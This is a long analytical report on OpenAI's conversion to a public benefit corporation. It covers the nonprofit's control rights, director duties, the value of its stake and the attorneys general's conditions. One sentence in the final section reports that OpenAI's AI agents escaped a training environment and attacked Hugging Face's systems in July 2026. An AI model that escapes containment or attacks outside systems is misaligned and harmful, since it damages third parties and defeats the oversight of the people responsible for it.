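| Who can enforce the mission | The attorneys general, by acting against the nonprofit's board | Large shareholders, including the nonprofit; the attorneys general only through the nonprofit |

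Whitmer and Wiblin thought the change in duties was as serious as the loss of direct management. Replacing the directors might not help, because the new ones would have the same duty to balance interests. Even a director who also sat on the nonprofit's board would have to weigh shareholders' interests when acting for the PBC. Wiblin added that investors might sue directors who simply followed the nonprofit's mission.

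Such a lawsuit looks unlikely to succeed. The Delaware Code protects a PBC director's balancing decision if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who held back a model on credible evidence of danger should pass that test easily, but directors who released the same model after a serious discussion would probably pass it too. The LLC's agreement required the company to put the mission first, whereas the PBC statute allows directors to do so but does not require it.

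Enforcement would weaken for a similar reason. Only significant shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its public benefit, and according to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case in which any had done so. The nonprofit would be a significant shareholder, and an attorney general could press its board to sue or to remove directors, but this would be a slow way to stop a product launch.

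OpenAI answered that the nonprofit's powers went well beyond an ordinary shareholder's vote. Directors usually listen to a body that can dismiss them all at any time, and investors could not outvote the nonprofit to install a more compliant board. Whitmer told Obsolete that he was glad of the power to hire and fire but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had over the LLC. He was right about the legal powers. How much the difference would matter in practice depends on whether the nonprofit's board would ever have used that direct control. In 2023 the nonprofit had full legal authority over the business but could not make Altman's dismissal last.

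The exchange of profit rights also changed the nonprofit's incentives. Suppose the dangerous model would add $10 billion to OpenAI's profits. The nonprofit's share would have been $200 million in the third tier of the old waterfall, but would be $2.5 billion with a quarter of the stock. The old structure gave the nonprofit more to gain from a release only above the caps, where it would have collected all the profits. OpenAI presented the link between profits and charitable funding as an advantage, telling Bonta that the funding would be "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". The link also meant that a board that blocked a profitable model would be cutting its own charity's budget.

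thezvi took a position between OpenAI and its harshest critics. He did not expect the board to restrain Altman if Altman chose to be reckless. But if Altman or other managers wanted to delay a dangerous model, they could do so knowing that the board would support them and that the structure would protect them from investors. Leaders of an ordinary company face heavy pressure to put profit first, so he considered this protection valuable. It is a smaller benefit than the old structure offered on paper, because it depends on the managers wanting to be careful in the first place.

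Most of the critics' objections had a legal remedy. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that directors' primary duty was to the mission, ahead of shareholders' interests. It also asked that the nonprofit have at least the powers it held under the LLC's agreement, including the power to fire executives, or else that an independent body enforce the duty. Whitmer saw an advantage in using the certificate because it would be public, while the LLC's agreement was private. Chan Loui told Bye that the nonprofit could also have a contractual right to veto decisions, and that contracts could limit investors' right to sue over lost profit. OpenAI's letter to Bonta did not offer to make the mission the directors' primary duty, and its list of decisions requiring the nonprofit's consent did not include releasing a model.

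## The recapitalization and the nonprofit's 26 percent (September 2025 to now)

OpenAI first gave a dollar value for the nonprofit's stake on 11 September 2025. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the stake would exceed $100 billion, slightly more than Musk had offered in February, but did not give a percentage.

When the recapitalization closed on 28 October, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new PBC, OpenAI Group. Microsoft got about 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47 percent. At OpenAI's valuation at the time of $500 billion, the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) put the value of Microsoft's shares at about $135 billion.

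The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that mark. OpenAI did not publish the formula. A tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. The warrant restores part of the nonprofit's old claim on extreme success, but with a much higher threshold.

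A search found no Money Stuff column on the September or October terms, but Levine was writing that autumn about how OpenAI might make money, which matters for the stake. He had summed up Altman's 2019 plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money". In *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, Levine (2025) recalled that by October the company was apparently getting into advertising, affiliate shopping links and porn. The nonprofit's old claim was better if OpenAI does create a godlike AI, but ordinary stock is probably much better if the profits come from businesses like these.

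### What the old claim would have paid

Levine's October 2024 figures for the waterfall are enough to estimate the lifetime profits at which the nonprofit's old claim and a 26 percent stake would be worth the same, although he did not make this calculation. On his assumed cap for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have collected about $5 billion of the first $272 billion in lifetime profits and every dollar after that. Above $272 billion, its old claim was therefore worth total profits minus about $267 billion, while a 26 percent stake is worth 0.26 times total profits. The two are equal at about $360 billion.

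| OpenAI's lifetime profits | The nonprofit's old claim | 26 percent of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.7 billion | $26 billion |
| $272 billion | $5 billion | $71 billion |
| $360 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $233 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $733 billion | $260 billion |

Levine had used OpenAI's valuation as a crude estimate of its lifetime profits. Using OpenAI's October 2025 valuation the same way leads to the $500 billion row, where the nonprofit is $103 billion worse off. The warrant offsets part of that loss. A tax filing valued it at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

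The $360 billion figure leaves out several things that favor the exchange:

- The actual caps were different from Levine's guess, and they were growing. Schizer's trial figures for 2023 put the dividing line at about $363 billion. If every cap had doubled before OpenAI paid anyone, the line would be about $730 billion.
- OpenAI sold more claims on its profits after October 2024, and by May 2025 some investors had no cap. If these newer investors had been entitled to a fifth of every dollar, the line would be about $490 billion.
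- A dollar of profit in 2045 is worth less than a dollar in 2030. The old claim paid last, so discounting reduces its value more than it reduces the value of stock.
- Some investors would not have put in money under the caps. SoftBank had made $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). A quarter of a well-funded company may be worth more than most of the excess profits of a poorer one.

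The figure also leaves out uncertainty, which favors the old claim because of its resemblance to an option.

Microsoft's stake provides a rough check on the nonprofit's. Microsoft's actual cap was $92 billion before the annual increases, which is 27 percent of lifetime profits of about $341 billion. At that level of profits, Schizer's figures would give the nonprofit about 21 percent, less than the 26 percent it received. Doubling all the caps doubles the profit figure but leaves both percentages the same. So the nonprofit did well relative to Microsoft, if Microsoft's 27 percent reflects an honest forecast of profits. It may not, because Microsoft could block the restructuring and had reason to demand a larger stake in return for its consent.

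### Whether the nonprofit was robbed

thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for over $500 billion. On the terms in the table, losses that large require lifetime profits of about $700 billion and just over $1 trillion. That is roughly what thezvi had in mind, since he thinks most of the money OpenAI could make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. He also thought Levine's $272 billion was too low, but higher caps would have left less for the nonprofit and made the loss smaller.

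OpenAI's defense is that the nonprofit can now get money sooner. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the waterfall, the nonprofit would have been paid last and might have waited decades only to receive nothing. The Foundation can sell shares much sooner, and money for AI safety or biosecurity would do more good before AGI exists than after.

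This is a good reason to accept less than the old claim might eventually have paid, but it doesn't show how much less. The shares are also not cash yet, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out.

Another defense is that OpenAI could not have raised enough money otherwise. thezvi accepts that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he sees no reason to remove the caps on money that earlier investors had already put in. He also dismisses the idea that investors would demand refunds, because people who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would hardly ask for their money back at $500 billion. He is probably right about the refunds. Keeping the caps on older investments would have been harder, because those investors could have used their approval rights to refuse a deal that lifted the caps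 only for new investors.

The attorneys general accepted the price without publishing a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal, and one of her stated aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's representation, in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Bonta promised in the same agreement not to object.

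Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is more cautious than thezvi. The group said it would be pleased if the nonprofit's shares and warrant together matched the expected value of its old claim, based on the profit forecasts OpenAI gave investors. It thought this unlikely but could not check without the details of the caps and the warrant. Comparing the two values seems the right standard. Because two states reviewed the deal, it is easier to argue that the nonprofit got a bad price than that the deal was a theft, but OpenAI kept private most of the numbers that could settle the matter.

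### The attorneys general's conditions

The states got more on control than on price. Even thezvi, who was "deeply disappointed" that they accepted the financial terms, was reasonably happy with the nonprofit's new powers.

The Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, as OpenAI had promised in May. Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. This rule replaces the usual balancing of interests on the questions where critics had most objected to it.

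The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over safety-related actions. This is a large improvement on the May plan. In Whitmer's hypothetical case of a lucrative but dangerous model, the committee could now stop the release without winning over or replacing the PBC's directors. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

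California also gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a material weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, which carry its power to appoint directors;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice gives Bonta's office time to go to court, though it doesn't give the state a veto, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general agreed not to object provided that OpenAI meets the conditions.

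Another condition requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable access to research, models and employees without charge, to help the nonprofit do its own work. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

### The gaps

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's direct management of the old LLC. Of the six safeguards the group had asked for in April, OpenAI kept a board with a majority of independent directors and readopted the charter, which contains its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. That promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so the group doubted it was legally binding. The mission takes priority only on safety and security, and the attorneys general have less to enforce because the nonprofit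 controls less of the business. The nonprofit lost the profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which once excluded AGI, now include AGI and run through 2032.

Not For Private Gain pointed out that the rule about safety decisions does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. The public also does not know exactly what the safety committee can do, because its powers come partly from an unpublished board document from September 2024. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain thought they would need full-time staff to oversee a company with thousands of employees.

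The overlap between the boards is a bigger problem. At closing, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the people who can dismiss the PBC's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. They also owe different duties on each board, except on safety and security. The states responded with annual training on these duties and, within a year, a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Bartlett, the Stanford law professor, expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role", but said the amount of overlap was a big open question (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, whom thezvi quotes, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

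Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. For now, this matters less than the overlap, because if the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the others need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to pass it.

Not For Private Gain also raised concerns about the warrant, which rewards the nonprofit if the share price rises tenfold within a fixed period. The nonprofit's safety committee decides whether to delay models that might produce that rise.

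### Events since the recapitalization

The Foundation's stake is now worth more than it was at closing. The tax filing valued the shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, or $167 billion with the warrant. By August 2026 OpenAI was buying back employees' shares at a valuation of $852 billion (Tiarsmith 2026, *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?*). A 26 percent stake would be worth about $221 billion at that valuation, but the Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others.

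The Foundation's spending has been small relative to its assets. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (protection against the risks of AI), but gave no timetable. It made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets. Giving has since sped up, and by December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing The New York Times.

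Some of the planned work is closer to the nonprofit's purpose than the health and education programs in the December 2024 plan. OpenAI lists independent testing of AI models, safety standards and foundational safety research, all under Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Not For Private Gain had warned that such work would create a conflict of interest, since good safety research might find expensive problems in OpenAI's own models. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

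In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. On 9 September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the PBC's board. The appointment came about six weeks before the states' deadline and added relevant expertise, which Not For Private Gain had asked for. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

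*OpenAI Report Card* also questions how independent the other directors are. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, it describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, about two months after the California agreement. Altman and Adam D'Angelo held stakes in Cerebras, and OpenAI counts D'Angelo as an independent director. Under the California agreement, the PBC's board decides who is independent.

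Musk's lawsuit did not undo the recapitalization. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Musk lost the case in 2026. He had argued that OpenAI betrayed its original mission, not that 26 percent was too little. Even so, much of what the public knows about the caps came from the trial.

OpenAI has not gone public, and in September 2026 it ruled out doing so that year. Altman said "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*). The delay makes it harder for the Foundation to turn its stake into cash, which weakens the argument that the Foundation gained money it could use sooner. But Altman also said OpenAI felt no pressure to list, which fits thezvi's view in May 2025 that the structure would at least protect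 managers who wanted to be careful.

Levine (2026), in *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, wrote that AI founders want to keep control partly because "all tech founders love control" and partly because they think their technology is too dangerous to fall into the wrong hands, which he joked were BlackRock's. At OpenAI, a charity rather than a founder has the power to choose directors. *Not For Private Gain* warned that if most of the charity's directors were loyal to the PBC, this power would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.
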